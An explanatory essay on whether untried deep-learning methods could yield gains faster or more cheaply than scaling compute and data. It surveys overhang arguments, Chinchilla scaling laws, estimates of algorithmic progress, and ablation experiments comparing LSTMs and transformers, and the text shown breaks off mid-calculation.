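# Whether untried deep-learning methods could outpace the scaling of compute and data

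## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Nearly all prominent AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring its error and changing the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Deep learning means training networks that have many layers. A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous quantity of text. Since the early 2010s, developers have used more computing power, or "compute", and more data to train each generation of neural networks, and the networks have become much more capable.

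Many researchers reason that if deep learning's gains came mainly from compute and data while theory and new methods lagged, much better methods may still be undiscovered. One good idea might then improve models as much as years of data-centre construction.

That conclusion combines three claims. The historical claim is that more compute and data have produced most of the progress so far. The existence claim is that much better methods are possible but are either undiscovered or not yet properly tried. The speed-and-cost claim is that researchers could develop such methods sooner, or for less money, than they could get the same gain from scale.

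The historical claim is weak evidence for the existence claim. If new methods have contributed little, that may be because few people looked, which would leave plenty to find, or because many people looked and there was little there. The historical claim could also be false, with clever methods responsible for most of the progress, and a great deal could still remain to be found. Arguably that would be the more encouraging case, since it would show that searching works. Even if a better method exists, it might take fifty years to find, or require so many large trial runs that finding it costs as much as scaling would have.

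### Overhang, and two names for one situation

The usual term for unused potential of this kind is "overhang", meaning a stock of something that sits idle until one missing piece allows it to be used quickly. In this claim, the stock is existing chips and data, and the missing piece is a method that would get much more out of them. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, uses the term in roughly this sense, to describe new algorithms that exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

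Other writers use "overhang" differently. *Hardware overhang*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, applies the word to running finished systems. In that sense, there is an overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when somebody completes the software for the first one. A forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, says the term has no agreed definition and offers another candidate, the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That kind of overhang requires no new method, only more chips in one place. In policy debates, people often use the word to argue for moving quickly. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, describes an influential opinion that inventing the algorithms for artificial general intelligence (AGI) early would be safer, because fewer chips would then be available to run them. Byrnes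 gives that argument little weight.

The discussion under the "taboo" post includes an objection to the existence claim. With arbitrarily good methods, human-level AI would need very little hardware, so the statement "we already have enough hardware" has almost no content. One commenter suggests counting only insights that researchers have a realistic chance of finding before training runs reach their maximum size. This restriction gives the statement content again, but turns it into a version of the speed-and-cost claim.

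The most confusing usage is in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a 2021 post by the forum writer lsusr. lsusr meant that hardware had run ahead of algorithms, and so named the overhang after what was in short supply instead of what was in surplus. As a result, the title suggests a surplus of algorithms waiting for chips. A commenter pointed out that the established term for hardware running ahead of algorithms was "hardware overhang", and lsusr agreed that this was the situation in question.

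The post makes five predictions:

1. Neural networks of the current kind use data so inefficiently that no amount of data or size will let them beat human brains in every domain (robotics aside).
2. The brain runs a radically different core learning algorithm, which improves much faster as its data grows.
3. A handful of scientific papers, comparable in length and complexity to Einstein's of 1905, could hold that algorithm.
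4. Once the mathematics is public, the algorithm will be running at scale on silicon in less than ten years.
5. Within ten years after that, a venture-backed startup will be able to afford to run it at a scale beyond the smartest human.

When asked how sure this was, lsusr answered "at least 10%". One reader gave the first three predictions 95%, 60% and 75%, but put the fourth far below 5% and the fifth far below 1%, arguing that each neuron has thousands of connections and a transistor only a few. The fourth and fifth predictions also count their years from a publication that has not happened, so no calendar date can refute them.

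The reasoning came a little later, from lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*. lsusr takes superintelligence to be physically possible and considers four things that could be holding it up: data, hardware, the difficulty of writing the software, and missing theory. lsusr rules out data because the internet holds more of it than a human genome plus a human lifetime, and hardware because, for existing algorithms, more of it "won't bring them to human level". lsusr calls the hardware claim controversial and offers no further argument for it. lsusr admits to ruling out software difficulty on gut instinct, and predicts that there will be no superintelligence by 2121 if the core algorithm is too complicated for a handful of papers. That leaves missing theory. lsusr is also more than 50% confident that the missing algorithm will run well enough on ordinary processors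 for a startup to build a superintelligence.

Two of the three eliminations are therefore little more than assertions. A commenter, Donald Hobson, also objected that old algorithms on more hardware and new algorithms on present hardware might both work, so the question is how much progress each route needs and how long it takes. He also doubted the forfeit, arguing that even if evolution stumbled on something very complicated, deep learning is fairly simple, and engineers could build something other than a brain.

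### Two readings of "The Bitter Lesson"

The most often cited text on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a more general method that can use much more computation overtakes it. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical models beat programs that contained facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton finds the same pattern in computer vision.

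On one reading, this means that methods do not matter and that researchers should just buy more compute and wait. Some of Sutton's sentences suggest this reading, such as "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation." If that reading were right, the existence claim would be false, or at least not worth acting on.

On the other reading, which fits the essay better, the methods that matter are the ones that can make use of compute. Sutton names two classes of method that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and somebody had to invent each version of them. The winners in his speech example were hidden Markov models, a particular piece of mathematics, and in vision they were networks with convolution (the same small filter applied at every position of an image). Sutton advises building in only "meta-methods" that can discover structure by themselves,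 which is advice about what sort of method to look for. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, Wentworth notes the common belief that AI progress came from throwing compute at rather dumb algorithms, and calls that interpretation of Sutton largely a mistake. This second reading leaves room for a large stock of undiscovered methods, but it narrows the search, because a clever technique that stops helping once compute is plentiful would be another failure like those Sutton lists.

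Sutton's essay also rests on an economic premise. He attributes the pattern ultimately to the falling cost of computation, which means that massively more of it "inevitably becomes available". An OpenAI comparison quoted by Wentworth put the cost improvement from Moore's law at 11-fold from 2012 to about 2020, or about 1.4-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for only part of that growth. Developers paid for much of the rest by spending more, so whether a new method is "cheaper than scale" is a real question, as it would not be if falling prices alone supplied the extra compute.

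### Architectures, compute and loss

Two network designs, or architectures, come up often. The LSTM ("long short-term memory") led language modelling before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so anything it will need later has to be kept in that summary. The transformer, published in 2017, is the design behind nearly all large language models. It lets each position in a text draw directly on every earlier position through an operation called attention. It can also process all the positions of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel.

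Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is calculated as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 means the model gave the right token a probability of about one in seven, as a geometric average.

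A scaling law is a fitted formula that ties loss to size, data or compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/Dᵇ is the penalty for training on finite data. The constants A and B set the scale of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training compute C is about 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token.

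The constants in the original paper were off because the fitting program had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted them, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and should reach a loss of about 2.53. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the predicted loss by about 0.40, to 2.13. A second hundredfold increase in compute, split the same way, lowers it by about 0.18, to 1.96.

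The formula also shows how a method can improve without extra compute. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their fits that Gopher was too large and trained on too little text, so they used the same architecture and compute budget to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests.

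*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the formula's guidance on splitting a compute budget held up. The formula's forecasts of loss are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the errors grew as the gap widened between the small runs used for fitting and the large runs to be predicted.

More importantly, the constants describe one family of methods on one body of text. A better method would have different constants, which could mean a lower A or B, or higher exponents. It could not push the loss below the true unpredictability of the text, but the fitted E is not exactly that limit. E was estimated from transformers alone, so it would also include any loss caused by a flaw in transformers that no increase in size could fix, and the fit could not separate the two.

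### The compute-equivalent gain

If a new method halved both A and B, it would be hard to judge from the loss alone how big an improvement that was, so researchers convert improvements into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conversion, called the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers train one model without the new technique, as efficiently as possible, using compute C, and another with the technique, also using C. They then estimate C′, the compute at which the old approach would match the second model's performance. The gain is C′/C.

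Suppose that, using 10²¹ FLOP each, an old method scores 40% on a test and a new method scores 50%. If the old method would need 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach 50%, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 5, and its 10²¹ FLOP count as 5 × 10²¹ FLOP of "effective compute".

Halving both A and B would halve the part of the loss above E. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and the best split between model size and data, that part falls in proportion to C to the power −0.178. Halving it by scale alone would take 2 to the power 1/0.178, or about 49 times the compute, so the gain would be about 49. Loss falls so slowly with scale that even modest-looking changes in the constants can match a large increase in hardware.

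The gain in that example is 49 at every budget because the exponents don't change, but a gain can also vary with compute. Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method matches the old one's result at C while using only C/f(C). If the new method has better exponents, f grows with compute. Suppose it doubles with every tenfold increase. A gain of 4 at 10¹⁹ FLOP then becomes 64 at 10²³. Innovations whose gain changes with compute are called scale-dependent, and they complicate the search for better methods. The scheme in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) includes advances that show no benefit at all at low compute. A researcher with a small budget could test such a method fairly and discard it, even if it would work very well at larger scale.

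The measure has other limits. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. A model that has learned to use a calculator, for example, has improved at arithmetic and perhaps nothing else. Better training data, rather than better algorithms, may also account for much of the measured progress, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, prefers the term "software progress" for everything that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. The same caution applies to widely cited estimates, such as the one in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) that the required compute halves roughly every eight months.

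### Tweaks, architectures and paradigms

"A better method" can mean a slightly different activation function or a replacement for deep learning, and the claim changes strength accordingly.

A tweak changes a component without changing the overall design. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writes that every frontier company regularly finds such improvements, often around 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Amodei runs Anthropic and gives no data for this, and his list also includes larger architectural changes and gains in hardware efficiency. A 2-fold gain would cut the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million. Few would dispute that more tweaks remain to be found. Ten 1.2-fold tweaks would give about a 6-fold gain if they combined perfectly. Amodei also observes that companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so at the level of tweaks,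 better methods and more scale reinforce each other.

A new architecture changes the network's design but still trains it by adjusting parameters to reduce error. The standard example is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The claim that another advance of that size remains to be found is much stronger, though it has a precedent.

A new learning paradigm changes how the system learns, but writers use "paradigm" for very different changes. Amodei uses "shifting the paradigm" for the 2024 move to training language models by reinforcement learning to write out chains of reasoning, which adds a stage on top of an ordinary pretrained model. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, means something much more radical, a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike deep neural networks. A new architecture would not count. He assumes for the sake of argument that the brain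 has such an algorithm and that people will work it out. He then judges it plausible, meaning a probability above about 25%, that training a transformative system with it would cost under $10 million. That would be an enormous overhang, but it depends on assumptions that Byrnes says he does not exactly believe.

For a paradigm of that kind, the compute-equivalent gain may not exist. Calculating it requires C′, an amount of compute at which the old method catches up. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, allow an old method to be scaled up with more compute, more parameters, matching data and some tuning, but no cleverer changes. If lsusr's first prediction is right, today's networks would never do some things under those rules, and no finite multiple of compute would measure the missing method's gain.

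## Estimates from the historical record of models

Developers rarely retrain an old design at increasing scales to measure a new one's compute-equivalent gain. Researchers instead estimate the rate of software progress from a long public list of past models, with release dates, test scores and, for some, estimated training compute. They do this in two ways.

The simpler way is to hold the score fixed. A researcher picks a level of performance, finds the models that reached it, keeps those that used less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to see how fast the compute needed fell. Hernandez and Brown did an early version of this for image recognition in 2020. They used AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, as their standard, and re-implemented popular later networks to see how much training compute each needed to match it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled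 photographs. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which means it halved about every 16 months, or fell roughly 1.7-fold a year.

Comparing the compute that different models needed to reach the same score is less reliable for language models, because few of them get the same score and companies often keep the compute secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such a comparison can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply that the compute needed for that performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

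The other way is to fit a single equation to all the models, predicting loss from size, data and date. This avoids having to choose a score, because the fit in effect averages over all of them. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this method needs a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

### A scaling law with a term for time

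The widely cited halving time of about eight months comes from the second method. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and their co-authors gathered more than 400 language models previously tested on one of three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank. For about 231 of them, they had all the values the equation needed: publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and loss on the test text. In the main analysis they used at most three models from any one paper, so that a few prolific groups would not dominate.

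They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both of its penalties shrink by a constant percentage each year:

L = (A/Nᵃ)·e^(−rt) + (B/Dᵇ)·e^(−st)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and r and s are the yearly rates at which the two penalties shrink. The team left out E, the unpredictability of the text itself, because they could not estimate it precisely from the data and including it hardly changed the results. In this equation, a year of progress has the same effect as giving every model somewhat more parameters and data than it had. The team tried about 90 versions, judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit, and chose one that explained about 91% of the variation in those held-out models.

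The amount of data needed for a given result halves every (b/s) × ln 2 years, which is about nine months with the fitted values b = 0.040 and s = 0.036. The same formula for parameters, with a = 0.068 and r = 0.004, gives about twelve years. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add, and the compute requirement halves in a little under nine months. The paper's median estimate is 8.4 months, and the 95% interval around it runs from 4.5 to 14.3.

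Those numbers are too uncertain to establish that nearly all the progress came from getting more out of the same amount of text, though they seem to suggest it. Neither r nor s differs significantly from zero on its own, and when one estimate is high the other is low, so only their combined effect is stable. As a rough check on that combined figure, the team used the fixed-score method to track the compute needed to match three older models. The halving times were 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM. These roughly agree with the combined figure, though they vary by a factor of 2.5 depending on the model matched.

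The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from better software between 2014, the year of the earliest model in the set with known compute, and 2023. Over the same years, the physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold. Together, these gains amount to 22 billion-fold growth in effective compute, and on a logarithmic scale a little under two-thirds of it came from physical compute. The team calls the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they do not claim that a tiny model with every modern technique could match a huge old one.

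They also split the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each factor adds to the improvement over the different orders in which the factors could be introduced. This attributes 60–95% of the gains to scaling up models and datasets, and 5–40% to better algorithms. The algorithmic share is about 41% for the step from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, and about 5% for the step from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2 in 2019.

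This is the best statistical support for the historical claim that compute and data produced most of the progress, but it doesn't show that improvements in method were slowing. The share credited to methods depends on how fast compute and data grew, and spending on compute rose very quickly after 2018. Had budgets stayed flat, the same improvements in method would have accounted for all of the progress. The paper also compared the rate of algorithmic progress before and after various cut-off years, and found no clear slowdown following the transformer and, if anything, a slight speed-up.

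The smooth time term also doesn't separate out the effects of individual inventions. In the main equation, moving from an LSTM to a transformer counts only as the average progress for the years in between. To measure the transformer's own effect, the team added a term that applied only to transformers and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of average progress. They add that this could be an underestimate, since the transformer may also have made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

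### Later estimates and their spread

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure, and most tests of broader ability last only a year or two before models reach the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues got round this by joining tests together. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one capability number per model and one difficulty number per benchmark, so that two models could be compared even if they had never sat the same test. They then wrote capability as

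capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b stands for the quality of the software. To find k, they looked within three families of Llama models from Meta, since the members of a family share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

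Because k is inside an exponent, small differences in it change the estimate greatly. The Llama 2 family gives 4-fold a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold, and the confidence intervals across the three families run from 1 to 50. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Other methods changed the estimate about as much. Estimating k from all models together gave 2.7- to 3.5-fold, which is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better software, and the regression attributes some of the effect of better software to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20-fold. Holding capability fixed gave a median of 10-fold and a range from 2 to 400.

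The highest headline figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The analysis applies the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fits a separate line at each score level. The median line falls 16-fold a year. A mean that weights the levels by the author's judgement is about 60-fold.

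The individual lines range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter took that spread as proof that the method was unreliable, and suspected that the result depended on two models notorious for brute-force training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author reran the numbers without them, the mean dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection about the two models but still considered the method unreliable. Both thought a fall of about 13-fold likely for the year from September 2025, though the commenter expected real progress to be slower than benchmark scores would indicate, because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks.

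"Catch-up" progress is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls after somebody first achieves it. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train small models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. An Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute. That saving required BERT to have been trained already, and distillation of this kind does not let a developer go beyond the best existing model with the same compute. Progress at the frontier matters far more to whether new methods could outpace scale, and the catch-up figures are a poor guide to it.

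In his essay on export controls, Amodei guesses that progress is "maybe ~4x/year", up from 1.68-fold a year in a paper his team published in 2020. The earlier figure is Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving expressed as a yearly rate. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho guesses about 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He adds that his guess could easily change.

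| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, models from 2023 on | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 200, around a personal forecast of 20 |
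| Amodei | A guess for 2025 | 4-fold | none |
| Anson Ho | A guess covering all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The narrowest range in the table is too narrow. The newsletter also reports a recalculation of the 2024 estimate on updated data, with a 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

### Companies choose how much compute to use

The time term in these equations treats software quality as a function of the date alone, which assumes that every laboratory has equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption biases the estimate, because laboratories' algorithms differ in quality and laboratories decide how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

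Suppose one company's algorithms are so much better than its rival's that it can release the leading model with a modest dataset. It has little reason to use more data, so the record will contain a good model trained on little data beside a worse one trained on a lot. A regression on this record will underestimate how much data helps. It will attribute progress that came from data to the time term, and so overestimate the rate of software progress. The bias can also go the other way. If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, the regression will attribute some of the engineers' achievements to data and underestimate the rate of software progress.

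Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of data-efficiency growth of 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation between a laboratory's data and the quality of its algorithms was +0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact estimates depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

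The data exponent b offers one clue to which case is real. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed and vary only the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, give a b of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gave 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress is s divided by b, an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce the 22,000-fold total to about threefold.

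Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, and the gap has another possible explanation. Most of the models in the 2024 dataset with known compute lie in a range where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes, so the data were not enough to distinguish between them. Individual comparisons also make a ninefold correction hard to believe. Ho's newsletter cites gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From such cases, Ho estimates progress of 2- to 5-fold a year, although some of that is catch-up if OpenAI distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model. Whitfill's objection is probably best taken as a reason to widen the intervals considerably in both directions. He proposes running experiments, or finding an event that changed how much compute laboratories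 used without also changing their algorithms.

### Data and post-training

Even a perfect estimate would measure everything that improved over time apart from the recorded inputs, which are only the numbers of parameters and tokens. If a developer replaces a billion tokens of junk with a billion tokens of textbook prose, D stays the same, the loss falls, and the difference appears in the equation as algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* lists this among its limitations. Ho now thinks, largely because of the researcher Beren Millidge, that better data may account for most of the measured gain. One of his reasons is that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at a 10-fold gain per year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that.

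Longer context may be another hidden part of the measured algorithmic progress. Models have come to use more of the preceding text when they predict the next token, which by itself lowers the loss. The yearly effect is 10–60% of the measured progress, according to a rough calculation in the 2024 paper. This could reasonably count as an improvement in method, since it took inventions to make long contexts practical, but it differs from learning more efficiently.

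The historical record leaves out real progress in post-training, which covers everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The 2024 paper excludes it by design. Later estimates include some of its benefits, but companies publish so little about the compute they use for it that nobody can work out a trend. Benchmark results suggest that post-training mattered. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after, and every model that advanced the frontier in their data from October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, their test also detected a change of pace in 38% of simulations that had none, and the break came some months before the first reasoning models appeared. Still, the historical estimates leave out almost all of the largest recent change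 in method, so they are a weak basis for saying that new methods have stopped producing gains.

### Byrnes on double counting

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, rejects both the eight-month halving estimate and Amodei's estimate of 4-fold a year. He thinks the transformer was a huge advance and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data also mattered. He thinks all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year.

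He challenges the eight-month figure with a thought experiment in which the field switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except scale until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the standard method would count an extra tenfold gain as algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms did not change in those years. The argument relies on the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer's gain depends on scale.

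The charge of double counting is aimed at Amodei. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time during training. The company buys many more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a way to get back to 60%, which they may record as a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency. But multiplying that by the growth in chips counts the same gain twice, because the company has just ended up with more chips at the old efficiency. Byrnes makes the same point about chips that can do cheaper, lower-precision arithmetic. Making a model train well at low precision takes real work, but the saving already appears in the price of hardware. Gains from keeping chips busier also have a ceiling, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

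Byrnes says that he has no experience of training language models and that Amodei has a great deal. He may also be reading Amodei too strictly. He takes the claim to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, but Amodei gave 4-fold a year as the rate "today" and thought it had sped up. A rate that rose steadily from 1.68-fold to 4-fold a year over seven years would compound to about 800-fold. That is still far more than Byrnes can find in the published improvements, so some double counting or a generous allowance for better data remains a plausible explanation for the gap.

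He tests his account on nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Nanochat reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less, seven years later. Byrnes suggests that the 600 might break down as follows:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from fitting the training program more closely to the chips
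- 8-fold from better data

GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat learns from a carefully filtered collection of educational text.

Only the 600 is close to a measurement. The split is Byrnes's guess at what would be consistent with his view, and he says he did not check it in detail. It is still useful because it shows how much the word "software" can cover. The first and third items reduce the cost of each arithmetic operation, not the number of operations. That leaves 5 × 8, or a 40-fold reduction in training compute, whereas a halving every 8.4 months for seven years would give about 1,000-fold. The gap could mean that the estimated halving time is too short, or that GPT-2 is a small model and the largest gains appear only at larger scales. If the guess is about right, new learning algorithms cut nanochat's training compute 5-fold in seven years, or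 about 1.3-fold a year, which is much less than the growth in compute budgets. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could test part of the split by training nanochat on text like GPT-2's.

### The falling price of running a model

*The Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper led by Hans Gundlach, measures the cost of running a finished model of a given quality, which the estimates above do not. After adjusting for competition between suppliers and for cheaper hardware, it finds that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3-fold a year. This number often appears beside the eight-month halving and Amodei's guess, and because all three are close, they look like independent confirmation of one fact even though this one measures something else.

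Byrnes accepts this third figure but denies that it confirms the others. A model is trained once but costs money to run each time someone uses it, so either cost can change without the other. A company that distils a large model into a small one makes the ability far cheaper to use, but it has to train the large model first. He thinks distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. If so, much of that fall depends on someone continuing to train larger and better models for the small ones to copy, and is not evidence that a developer could have reached the same ability without the scale.

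## Experiments that rerun old and new architectures

The historical estimates model software progress as a function of time, so they can't show whether a year's gain came from ten new inventions or from one old invention that became more valuable as training runs grew. To find out, researchers have to train old and new designs on the same data and at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models, then checked how much of the 22,000-fold gain extrapolated from the historical record they could explain.

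The first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, from November 2025, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. The latest version lowers that figure to 3,360-fold, but the abstract in the programme of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, still gives the older one. Most commentary on the work also uses the older totals.

### Removing improvements one at a time

The team began with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to measure its contribution. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one part with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

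Most of the improvements gave less than a 2-fold gain. The largest gain from normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the network to keep them in a steady range) was 87%, from doing it before each layer's main operation instead of after. Simplifying the rescaling added another 9%. The choice of schedule for shrinking the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made less than a 5% difference. AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, was 1.67 times as efficient as plain gradient descent.

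All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements evidently overlap. One plausible reason is that several of them fix the same problem, such as unstable training, so a network that already has one fix gains little from the next. In Amodei's picture, companies steadily collect small multipliers, but ten 1.2-fold tweaks that overlapped as much as these did would give only about 3.5-fold instead of 6-fold.

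The team drew on other people's work for two further items, the mixture-of-experts design and the tokenizer. Mixture-of-experts splits parts of a network into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so that a model can have more parameters without a matching rise in compute. They put its gain at no more than 2-fold. A bad tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can raise training costs by 68%, but they left this effect out of their totals because historical comparisons are scarce. Even with generous allowances for what they did not test, they found less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

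An improvement that scores low in these tests can still be useful. Several of the changes that barely reduced the compute needed made training more stable, and some inventions outside the study, such as ways of splitting one model across many chips, made very large runs possible.

### Why a better exponent makes the gain grow

To look for the source of the missing factor of several hundred, the team tested whether gains change with scale. They trained three designs at a range of sizes: an LSTM built to a strong 2017 recipe, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer with four of its components replaced by older versions. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The team trained them all on the same web text, cut into passages of 128 tokens. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips of a type released in 2017.

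For each design, they took the best loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted 1.9 for the unpredictability of the text, and fitted a power law to the resulting reducible loss. This loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for the LSTM, −0.089 for the retro transformer and −0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers therefore improve with compute at almost the same rate, and the LSTM improves more slowly.

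To see what this does to the compute-equivalent gain, let the old method have a reducible loss of P·C^(−a) after C FLOP, and the new method Q·c^(−b) after c FLOP. (These a and b are exponents of compute, unlike the ones for parameters and data in earlier formulas.) The two methods perform equally well when

P·C^(−a) = Q·c^(−b)

Solving for c gives the compute that the new method needs:

c = (Q/P)^(1/b) · C^(a/b)

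The gain is C divided by c:

C/c = (P/Q)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, 1 − a/b is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing with compute. With a = 0.067 and b = 0.093, the gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

Developers have a budget for the transformer, though, and want to know how large an LSTM it would replace. Written in terms of the transformer's compute, the same gain is (P/Q)^(1/a) · c^(b/a − 1), which grows as c^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase. The growth looks faster because the LSTM's compute has to rise by more than tenfold to keep up. The paper's fitted constants, P = 39.7 and Q = 86.2, give these values:

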